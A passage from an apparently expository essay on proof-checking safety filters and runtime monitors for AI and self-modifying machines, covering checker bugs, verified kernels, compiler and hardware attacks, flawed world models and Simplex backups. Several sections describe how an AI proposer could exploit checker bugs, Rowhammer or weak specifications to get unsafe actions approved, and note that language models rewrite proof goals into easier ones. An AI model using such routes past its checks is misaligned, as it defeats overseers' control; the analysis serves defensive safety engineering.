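The proposer may not even need to find a shared mistake, because a false proof can combine a different bug in each checker, as the Collatz disproof did. The risk then depends on how often both checkers have a bug that the proposer can exploit. Suppose each checker independently has a one in 20 chance of containing such a bug on any given day. Both will have one on about one day in 400, or roughly once a year, and if the bugs can be combined, the filter will accept a proof for any action that day. These figures are invented, but they show how a safeguard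 whose chance of failure looks like one in a million can be far weaker against deliberate attack.

Designers can make the attack harder by keeping one checker out of the proposer's training. If the proposer gets no feedback on which proofs that checker accepts, training can't reward it for getting invalid proofs past the checker. This helps less if the proposer can read the checker's source code.

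Adding checkers can also block valid proofs, because the filter can act only on proofs that all of them accept. Some entries in the Arena reject valid proofs, decline them or run out of time. A machine with five checkers might fall back on its default action much more often than a machine with one, which is dangerous if the default is bad.

### Many kernels or less in the kernel

The bugs of 2026 led to a public disagreement about how to design a proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, favours many independent kernels. After the Collatz case, according to Openwall (2026), he expected more such cases and commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." His slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describe the kernel as infrastructure for AI safety, because agents that learn from rewards will exploit every shortcut. In a June presentation,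 Lean (2026) invited anyone to build a kernel and argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. In the extracts that skybrian published from his postmortem of the Collatz case, de Moura maintains that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, asked in a post on Machine Logic why so much is in the kernel to begin with. He acknowledged that Isabelle could have bugs too, writing that for all he knew, somebody would discover "a new and monstrous bug" the next day.

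Much of Lean's kernel deals with data types, including the nested ones that the Collatz disproof exploited. In *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, ammkrn explains that the kernel also directly supports families of types that refer to one another and checks each new type against a list of conditions.

Isabelle and HOL Light keep this work outside the kernel. When a user defines a type of trees, an ordinary program constructs the trees from simpler objects and proves the rule for reasoning about them, using only the kernel's basic rules. If the program omits a condition, it fails to prove the rule or proves a less useful one, but it can't produce a false theorem because the kernel checks each step.

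The main argument for a larger kernel is efficiency. Lean's kernel can evaluate a function directly, so a long calculation may take up one line of the stored proof. HOL Light has to carry out the same calculation in many basic steps. This is manageable for a prover that discards the steps afterwards, but a system that stores its proofs for other checkers would have to store all of them. De Moura's preference for independent rechecking therefore partly explains the large kernel that Paulson questions.

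A safety filter may not need as rich a logic as a mathematics library. The pool controller needs arithmetic and some facts about pumps, and could manage without nested types. Its designers could choose a simple logic and still use several checkers, each easier to write and inspect. A filter for a general-purpose agent may need the richer logic if proofs in a simpler one would be too long to find or store.

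Lean's developers have also added checks within the kernel. Since August, the kernel has checked the reasoning rules it generates for new types, which it used to install unchecked (Lean, 2026). It also rejects calculations with numbers that take up more than 128 MB of memory, so that its arithmetic software handles only sizes of numbers on which it has been used extensively.

### Milawa and its replaceable checker

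More checkers and smaller kernels make mistakes less likely, while a correctness proof can rule out whole classes of them. Milawa, which Jared Davis developed at the University of Texas at Austin, has a kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp code. Magnus Myreen and Davis verified it in HOL4, another prover for higher-order logic. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the Lisp code follows the logic, and that a program called Jitawa runs Lisp code correctly. Their proof about Jitawa covers its machine code, the instructions the processor carries out. Together these results show that Milawa, running on Jitawa, prints only true theorems.

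Milawa can also replace its own checker, so it faces a small version of the self-modification problem. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only basic steps. A user who wants a faster one, which accepts larger steps, must first prove this in Milawa:

if the new checker accepts S, then S has a proof in basic steps

Milawa then switches to the new checker.

Löb's theorem does not prevent Milawa from verifying a new proof checker, because Milawa must prove only that every formula the new checker accepts is provable in Milawa's logic, not that the formula is true. Milawa's program then accepts those formulas as theorems, a step that is not itself a theorem in its logic. Myreen and Davis justified that step in a separate theorem prover, HOL4.

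The method depends on the logic proving only true statements about which proofs exist. The theory PA* adds to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. PA* is consistent, but it proves that every statement has a proof in PA*. A machine that used PA* and followed Milawa's procedure could therefore install a checker that accepts everything. The proof in HOL4 rules this out for Milawa because it shows that Milawa's logic is sound.

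### Candle and its exact theorem

Candle is a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022. It runs on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source program should. Abrahamsson and his colleagues proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the whole running program, including the built-in compiler that handles users' commands.

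The logical part came earlier, from Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. Their central theorem can be written as

if is_set_theory(mem), then for all T, H and c: if (T, H) ⊢ c, then (T, H) ⊨ c

Here mem is a membership relation, which specifies which objects belong to which sets, and is_set_theory(mem) means that mem satisfies a short list of standard axioms, for example that the subsets of any set themselves form a set. T is the theory, including any axioms the user has added, H is a list of assumptions, and c is the conclusion. ⊢ means that c can be derived by HOL's rules, and ⊨ means that c is true in every interpretation built from these sets that makes T's axioms and the assumptions in H true.

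Kumar and colleagues also proved that a kernel written in CakeML produces only theorems the rules allow. They included the rules for introducing new definitions, which earlier work by John Harrison had left out. This matters in practice because Lean's kernel went wrong on definitions in July.

The theorem does not rule out false axioms. If T contains the stuck gauge's reading, then "adding 30 litres is safe" is true in every interpretation where T's axioms hold, but the real world is not one of those interpretations. If T's axioms contradict each other, no interpretation makes them all true, so T ⊨ φ holds trivially for every conclusion φ. A verified checker with the pool controller's four pump axioms would still approve adding 50 kg of chlorine.

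With Candle, people no longer have to trust the kernel's code, the compiler or the language's supporting software without proof. They still have to trust HOL4, which checked Candle's correctness proof, as well as the operating system, the hardware and a mathematical description of the processor. A bug in HOL4 matters only if the proof about Candle happens to depend on it. That is less likely than a bug affecting a proof designed by a hostile proposer.

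### Why Gödel's theorem allows this

HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), so Candle's soundness proof is a proof in HOL about HOL. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the proof needs an extra assumption, namely that a suitable collection of sets exists.

HOL can prove that some relation satisfies is_set_theory, but it cannot prove that one exists with an infinite set in it, so this has to be assumed. The assumption is modest by the standards of set theory. HOL has an axiom that there are infinitely many objects, so without an infinite set, HOL's axioms would have no interpretation and the soundness theorem would be trivially true. If there is one, the theorem implies that HOL is consistent.

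Harrison dealt with the same limit in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, using two versions of the result. Write I for an axiom that a sufficiently large set exists:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with the added axiom I proves that HOL is consistent.

In both cases, the theory used for the proof is stronger than the theory the proof is about. Logicians call this a relative consistency proof, because it shows that one theory is consistent if another is.

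Neither version should reassure someone who seriously doubts HOL. But most faults in checkers are ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting a condition or confusing two variables with the same name, rather than inconsistencies in the logic. The person writing the correctness proof must go through every case in the code, and a forgotten condition shows up as a case that can't be proved. If HOL were inconsistent, they could prove that case anyway, but only if they came across a contradiction by accident.

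The other half of the work is to prove that the checker accepts a proof only if each step follows the rules. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit this, because the claim is about what a program does with strings of symbols, and it can be true even if the rules are inconsistent.

### MetaRocq, Lean4Lean and Metamath Zero

Other projects apply the same method to richer logics. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, describes Rocq's logic within Rocq and includes a type checker that its developers have verified there. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* reports that this work uncovered a bug that made Rocq's official checker reject something it should have accepted. The bug didn't threaten soundness, and Rocq's developers fixed it. MetaRocq's developers have also verified the step that removes proofs from a program to leave code that a computer can run.

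MetaRocq assumes that every calculation in Rocq's logic eventually finishes. Rocq can't prove this about itself, because such a proof would also prove that Rocq is consistent. If every calculation finishes, any proof of False could be reduced to its simplest form, but no proof of False in simplest form exists.

Lean4Lean is Mario Carneiro's checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Because Lean is also a language for proofs, Carneiro can prove theorems about the checker's code, and he has done so for parts of it. The work has already exposed one soundness bug, but the part of the checker that shared the Collatz bug did not yet have a proof.

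Carneiro gives an ordinary mathematical proof that Lean's whole logic is consistent if ZFC, the usual set theory, remains consistent when one adds, for every number n, the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. Inaccessible cardinals are infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Most set theorists find them unproblematic, but a designer who uses Lean for a pool filter relies on far stronger assumptions than the chlorine calculations require.

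Metamath Zero, another of Carneiro's projects, uses a very simple logic so that the whole checker can be small. When he described it in 2020, it could check a large library of set theory in less than a fifth of a second. He aimed to prove, in Metamath Zero itself, that the checker's machine code accepts only correct proofs, and then to use the checker as a basis for trusting more complicated systems. Users choose their own axioms, so the intended theorem is that any accepted statement follows from those axioms. Proving this doesn't require proving that the axioms are consistent.

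Each of these proofs applies only to a particular program. If a self-modifying machine replaces its checker, the old checker's correctness proof does not cover the new checker, and the machine needs either a new proof or a procedure like Milawa's.

### The compiler

A correctness proof for source code covers the running machine only if the compiler translates the code correctly. This is a known problem for seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code has a machine-checked proof. Heiser (2026) notes that anyone relying on the proof must still trust the C compiler, "which is likely buggy". The compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The definition of C is also ambiguous, so the compiler may give a line a different meaning from the one used in the proof. Trail of Bits exploited a related gap in Lean with its "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

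In 1984, Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a more alarming possibility. An attacker modifies a compiler so that when it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a second, hidden password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this change, so the attacker adds another, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source code. After compiling this version, the attacker deletes both changes from the source. The source code is then clean, but every compiler that people build from it with the infected compiler is infected too.

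The same attack would work on a proof filter. An infected compiler could detect when it is compiling the checker and insert a rule that accepts any proof containing a certain name. A proof about the checker's source code would still be correct, but it would no longer describe the program that runs.

CakeML's developers have a strong defence against a corrupted compiler. They ran the CakeML compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, as a calculation in logic, which produced the machine code and a proof that it matches the source. No ordinary compiler generated that code. However, HOL4 itself runs on software that an ordinary compiler built, so a determined attacker could try to corrupt the proof instead. The attacker would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about this particular compiler without causing noticeable errors elsewhere.

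David Wheeler developed a defence that takes less work and uses a second compiler from an unrelated source. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean and gives the same output every time, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit, so a difference is a warning. The test misses the attack if both compilers contain the same hidden change.

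The software libraries that a proof checker uses also need scrutiny. Lean's kernel uses the GMP library for large numbers. An independent checker that does its own arithmetic would catch errors caused by bugs in GMP, but one that also calls GMP might miss them.

### Faults in memory and processors

Even correct machine code can give a wrong answer if the hardware fails. Cosmic rays and ageing components occasionally change a single bit in a computer's memory. In binary, the water tank's limit of 100 litres is 01100100. If the first bit changes, it becomes 11100100, or 228. A machine that read this corrupted limit would let the proposer add 150 litres to a tank with room for 40. Many servers use memory with extra bits that allow it to correct a single error, but not every combination of errors.

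Repeating a check on a second machine protects better against random hardware faults than against bugs. Suppose a random fault makes one check in a billion wrongly accept a bad proof. If the faults are independent, two machines would both accept a bad proof about once in a billion billion checks. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for these faults than for bugs, because whether a cosmic ray hits one computer doesn't depend on the proof or on what happens in another building.

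The calculation fails if the fault comes before the two checks, for instance in the only stored copy of the safety sentence. It also fails if the processor's design is wrong. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processors turned out to give slightly wrong answers to certain division problems. Every flawed chip made the same mistakes, so rerunning a calculation on a second one would have given the same wrong answer. Designers can reduce this risk by using processors from different manufacturers, as they would use checkers from different programmers.

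Hardware faults can also be caused deliberately. A proposer that runs on the same computer as the checker might be able to use the Rowhammer attack to change bits in the checker's memory. Running the checker on a separate machine, which receives only the finished proof, removes that opportunity.

A program also has to compare the two machines' answers and start the pump. That program can be a few lines long, and engineers can build it in simple, well-tested hardware, but it is still part of the trusted base. Harrison admits he has "no fully satisfactory answer" to a sceptic who doubts the compiler, operating system and hardware all at once.

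## Correct proofs about a wrong model of the world

Even if a machine has a consistent theory, a verified checker and perfect hardware, a proof establishes only its conclusion, and only for a world in which the axioms are true. The filter can therefore approve a harmful action because the world model is wrong or because the specification omits something that matters.

### A car on a wet road

A self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. Its theory has the axiom that full braking takes at least 8 m/s off its speed every second. The proposer suggests keeping up speed until the lorry is 30 m away and then braking fully, and supplies this proof:

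1. The car starts braking at 20 m/s and loses at least 8 m/s every second, so it stops within 2.5 seconds.
2. Its average speed while braking is at most 10 m/s, so it covers at most 25 m.
3. 25 is less than 30, so the car does not reach the lorry.

A car that brakes at rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a stationary lorry, and a proof that it can stop in time assumes the braking rate of a dry road. On a wet road the brakes may manage only 4 m/s per second, and the car then needs 50 m. After 30 m its speed is still √(20² − 2 × 4 × 30) = 12.6 m/s, so it hits the lorry at about 46 km/h. The theory used in the proof contains no contradiction, and any number of independent checkers would accept the proof.

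The designers could assume weaker braking. If the axiom set the braking rate at only 4 m/s per second, the filter would let the car get within 30 m of the lorry only at 56 km/h or less. At 1 m/s per second, the rate for ice, the limit would be 28 km/h. A car that used the ice limit all year would be much safer but very slow, and its proofs would still not cover a burst brake line.

The specification can fail even when the model is right. Suppose the road is dry and the car stops after exactly 25 m, which puts it on a level crossing. If Safe(a) means "the car does not hit anything ahead of it", the proof is correct and its conclusion is true, but a train is coming from the side. The model might even include the railway line, but the specification doesn't require the car to keep off it.

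AI models can also introduce specification errors. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026), a message to a system safety mailing list, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one to prove, without proving that the two are equivalent. The travel agent from earlier cannot do this, because the Airlock forms the statement to be proved. But designers who ask a language model to translate "keep passengers safe" into logic could get a statement that is easy to prove and much too weak.

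### Two bugs outside the proofs

Compression software is an easy case for formal proof, because it only turns one string of bytes into another. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in spring 2026. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Anthropic's model Claude would not give up early on seeing that the code was verified. Claude then looked for faults, mainly by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours (105,823,818 runs), wrote by hand 48 attack files modelled on known weaknesses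 in zlib, and found two faults.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file itself. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program does make this check. The agents had not proved anything about this part of lean-zip, so the bug did not make any theorem false.

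The other fault was in how Lean's runtime reserves memory. To store n bytes, it reserves 24 + n. The largest number it can represent is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger sums start again from zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes but allows the program to read far more data into them, which overwrites adjacent memory. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. No theorem about lean-zip's code could have exposed it, because those theorems assume that the runtime works.

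In nineteen hours of fuzzing, Claude found no memory faults in the code that the agents had written in Lean. This does not prove that there are none, but an earlier test had a similar result. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, and found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

The theorem about compressing and decompressing is also weaker than it looks. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it if the decompressor did the same. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, while an attacker can send any file. The agents proved other theorems about the file format, so lean-zip does compress. But someone told only that "lean-zip is proved correct" would not know which of these properties the proofs covered.

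### World model, specification and verifier

A programme called guaranteed safe AI aims to extend this kind of proof from software to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out the programme. The paper argues that testing alone can't give enough confidence in powerful systems, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds, and it compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

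A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

- The world model answers questions about what would happen if the AI produced a given output.
- The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The evidence can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

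The car's braking axiom is a tiny world model, and "the car does not hit anything ahead" is its specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if they worked. At the bottom, level 0 has no model, only assumptions hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is one with a formal proof that it agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 has no model and requires safety in every possible world. Hardly any claim about braking would pass at level 5, because the brakes fail in some possible world.

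Specifications fall on a similar scale, from none at all, through hand-written rules for a few limited properties, to a complete account of everything people might want in every context. Engineers routinely write the limited kind for robots and aircraft. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. The designers could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

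A model can also include doubts about itself. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a car that makes ten decisions a second and has an ε of one in a million, the formula guarantees at least a 96% chance of an hour without a violation. Over 100 hours, the guarantee falls below 3%. The true chance may be far higher, since most errors in a model do not cause a crash.

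Someone also has to find ε. Engineers could estimate it from ordinary driving, but a thorough search tends to find a model's errors, just as it tends to find contradictions. The model can then be wrong far more often about the actions the filter approves than about the ones the engineers measured.

### Whether anyone can write the model

The most common objection is that the physical and social world is too complicated to model accurately enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, that a proof could limit the risk from a machine that makes DNA to order. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology this would need to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell, far simpler than a human cell. A proof that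 a new virus is harmless would have to model whole human bodies over years.

Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because a prediction also needs to start from the right facts. The water tank overflowed because its gauge was stuck, even though the arithmetic was correct. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from the laws of physics. People would have to infer those facts from data and allow for uncertainty. Critics answer that collecting such data is often the hardest part of building a model. In 2024, Google researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

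The paper gives three replies to the general objection. One is that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. The guarantee is then not overstated, but it might be too weak to justify letting the machine act in the domains that worry people most.

Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. But a plan can succeed if the planner understands the few things the plan depends on, while a safety proof has to cover every side effect the specification forbids. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form nobody can audit, or may not exist until the dangerous AI does.

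Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, but in a world model they are at least written down. This is probably the best argument for the programme. The car's designers can read that braking slows it by "at least 8 m/s every second" and ask whether that holds in rain. If the same belief were spread across the weights of a neural network, they might never think to ask.

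Dalrymple and colleagues propose a model that lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to prove that the system is safe in every case. If a pedestrian might step into the road 5 m ahead of a car at any moment, and the car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, it must pass at no more than √(2 × 8 × 5) = 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. That is a sensible speed for a busy street. The method works less well for a chatbot, because almost no advice is provably harmless if a reader might do anything with it.

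Supporters of the programme also point out that engineers need not prove anything about arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. This has worked for software. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But those proofs covered only the software's behaviour and did not show that the helicopter could not crash.

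### A move towards software in 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design in its research agenda, but calls world models with formal guarantees "challenging to construct". The largest test of the idea is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple launched the programme and still advises it, but Ammann, another of the 17 authors, has taken over as director.

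The programme's 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", much like an action filter. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to tools that let any AI write models, specifications and proofs. It is due to end in late 2027.

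The agency has also turned towards computer security. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, and it has cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. First-round physical projects, including one on the supply of medicines, will run to completion.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and does not say that modelling the physical world has failed. But the programme now focuses on programs and chips, which people designed and can describe exactly, so it will provide less evidence about the objection critics press hardest. Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on specifications and assumptions as AI makes proofs easier to produce, and the programme is funding ways for people to audit both. She also lists a problem that better proofs do not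 solve: how someone who did not produce a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them.

### Monitors that check the model

A machine can also check its model against what happens while it runs. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, derives this check from the model that engineers have already proved safe. The check is needed because, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, a proof about a mathematical model makes a real machine safe only to the extent that the model fits the machine.

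The proof that engineers complete beforehand has the form

A → [α]P

Here α is the model of the controller and its surroundings, A describes the permitted starting states, and P is the safety property. The formula means that if the system starts in a state satisfying A, then every state α can reach satisfies P. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that the monitor takes two measured states, ω and ν, and checks whether α could lead from the first to the second. If it could, and ω satisfies A, then ν must satisfy P. ModelPlex turns this check into a formula about measurements, which the machine can evaluate quickly, and proves that the formula is correct.

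For the car, part of the formula would be

v⁺ ≤ v − 8t

where v is the speed when full braking starts and v⁺ is the speed t seconds later. Half a second after the car starts to brake from 20 m/s, it should be going at 16 m/s or less. On the wet road it is still going at 18, so the formula is false and the monitor reports that the model does not fit.

If the car began to brake 30 m from the lorry, this warning comes too late to help, because the car has 20.5 m left and needs another 40.5 m to stop. If it had instead tested its brakes for half a second from 60 m away, it would have 50.5 m left and could stop 10 m short of the lorry by continuing to brake. Without the warning, it would have released the brakes and carried on, since according to its own model it had plenty of room.

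A ModelPlex monitor can also check a command before the machine carries it out. If an unverified controller chooses a command that the verified model does not allow, a fallback command replaces it before it does any harm. But errors in the model of the surroundings show only in their physical effects. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that the monitor detects a departure from the model as early as possible, so the fallback could still recover "in the model" if it took over at once. On the wet road, the fallback is full braking, and the proof that it works relies on the same wrong braking rate.

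Monitors also miss errors that have not yet affected any measurement. While the car drives at a steady speed, its readings are the same on wet and dry roads, so they fit the model until the car brakes. The monitor would never report the level crossing, because the error there was in the specification, not the model.

### Backup controllers

When a monitor raises an alarm, another controller has to take over. Control engineers have used the Simplex design for this since the 1990s. It has a powerful but unverified controller, a simple, verified backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

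The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that state onward. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a lorry 10 m ahead is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

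The decision module therefore has to look at least one step ahead. Suppose it runs every tenth of a second, and the main controller can accelerate the car by at most 2 m/s per second. Before the next check, the car could travel 2.0 m and reach 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 25.5 m to stop on a dry road. The module must switch to the backup if the lorry is less than 27.5 m away, even though the car could stop in 25 m if it braked now.

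Under these conditions, a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, even if the main controller is as unreliable as the proposer in a proof-based filter. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that this holds only if the backup and the decision module both run correctly. If they shared a faulty runtime with the main controller, like the one lean-zip's code ran on, one bad input could disable all three.

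The backup does not always need to be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a decision module that checks the backup's plan while the system runs. In one case study, the neural networks that keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding occasionally give unsafe commands. Designs like this keep the last plan that passed the check and follow it if a newer one fails or arrives too late. The stored plan is safe only if the model used to check it was right.

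*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a similar limit for fast checks that look one step ahead. These checks' guarantees are only as good as the calculations behind them, and cautious calculations make the system switch to the backup more often than necessary.

### Backups that share the mistake

On the wet road, the car's decision module would work as designed. It would hand over to the backup 27.5 m from the lorry, and the backup would brake as hard as it could. The car would still hit the lorry at 13.4 m/s, or 48 km/h, because the designers calculated the switching distance using the same braking rate that the main controller's proofs assumed. With the true rate of 4 m/s², the module would have needed to switch 53 m from the lorry.

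*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a system share the same design faults, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces this overlap. The car's backup could estimate the road's grip from the wheels instead of relying on the axiom. It might still make errors of its own, but probably not on the same roads as the main system.

The same applies to a contradictory theory. Suppose the pool controller's decision module looks for a proof, in the controller's own theory, that the backup is not needed. The contradiction about pump 3 yields that proof, just as it yielded the proof that 50 kg of chlorine was safe. A chlorine sensor wired directly to a valve does better because it doesn't use the axioms. If the pipe lets through at most 100 g of chlorine a minute, 50 kg would take more than eight hours. A sensor that closes the valve when the chlorine reaches the concentration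 2 kg would produce would stop the flow after about 20 minutes.

This protection works only if the chlorine arrives slowly and the engineer sets the sensor's limit independently of the knowledge base. A sensor is no help if the machine can add 50 kg at once. And if the knowledge base wrongly gives the daily limit as 200 kg and the engineer copies that figure, the valve will stay open for all 50 kg.

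In a machine that rewrites itself, the backup must also be kept where a rewrite cannot change it. The Simplex guarantee depends on the backup still being there at the next step. A single rewrite that overwrites the backup can make every recoverable state unrecoverable, while all the readings from the pool or the road remain normal.

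## Checking each modification by proof or by test

A self-modifying machine has to decide whether to install each new version of itself that its proposer suggests. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no program can correctly determine whether every possible version is safe. A machine can still check its modifications, but it must either reject some safe ones or accept some chance of error.

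### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about properties of a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

Suppose a program D could correctly classify every pool controller as safe or unsafe, where "safe" means that the controller never adds more than 2 kg of chlorine a day. An engineer could then write a controller X that runs D on X's own text, adds 50 kg if D outputs "safe", and does nothing if D outputs "unsafe". D is wrong about X in both cases, so no such D exists.

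X is contrived, but more natural programs are hard to judge too. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A controller could test these numbers one by one and add 50 kg if it found an exception. It would be safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so D could settle the conjecture by checking a short program. The usual proof of Rice's theorem generalises this example by replacing the search for an exception with an arbitrary program, so that D could determine whether that program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

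Rice's theorem applies only to a checker that must answer correctly for every program. A proof-based filter doesn't have to meet that requirement, because it can reject a version that has no proof without showing that it is unsafe. The theorem does mean that a filter that always reaches a decision and never approves an unsafe version will reject some safe ones.

### An impossibility claim about machines that change

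Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to machines that modify themselves. He represents a safety property P as a set of functions, and a program is safe if the function it computes is in P. A "transition operator" Φ is a computable rule that turns every program x into its next version, Φ(x). His theorem has three main conditions:

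- If two programs behave alike, their next versions also behave alike.
- The program that never produces any output is unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program x whether

x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe

The first condition implies that "keeps its safety status at the next step" is itself a property of behaviour. The second implies that the silent program has this property, and the third implies that some other program lacks it. Rice's theorem therefore applies.

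Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine from a system's present safety whether its next version will be safe. He adds that a lasting guarantee is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

This conclusion goes further than the theorem. Suppose a pool controller takes the number of the day and outputs a dose, and is safe if the dose never exceeds 2 kg. The rule of change moves each dose halfway towards 2 kg, except that a dose of zero becomes 50 kg. This rule meets all the conditions. A safe controller will stay safe only if it never gives a dose of zero, and no algorithm can determine this for every safe controller. But a controller that gives 1 kg a day is easy to prove safe. Its later versions give 1.5 kg, 1.75 kg, 1.875 kg and so on. It changes forever but stays safe, because moving a dose between 0 and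 2 kg halfway towards 2 kg keeps it between 0 and 2 kg.

His own example of the theorem is weaker still. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and each modification deletes every answer except the one to input 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe at the next step. An algorithm that always answers "it will become unsafe" is therefore right about every program already known to be safe. The theorem holds here only because it also covers programs whose present safety is unknown.

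Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem need not apply if designers limit the machine to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though he says this would sacrifice some of its ability to improve. He also argues that a second general AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would also modify itself and need its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress because its designers can keep its code fixed. It only has to check the proof that the machine supplies, not predict what the machine will do.

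### Choosing changes that are easy to verify

The main reply to arguments from Rice's theorem is that a machine writes its own modifications, so it can write ones it knows how to verify and doesn't have to verify arbitrary programs. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, made this argument to Benja Fallenstein in the comments on an online post, *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*.

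Steinhardt imagined a program whose rewrites replace only the function that chooses its actions. He suspected that comparing two arbitrary functions of this kind would be undecidable, but pointed out that the designer or the machine chooses the new one. He suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many classes. The machine then draws an arrow from one class to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. The resulting diagram over-approximates the program's behaviour, because it includes every step that could happen and may include some that never do. Because the diagram is finite, a computer can check every path through it.

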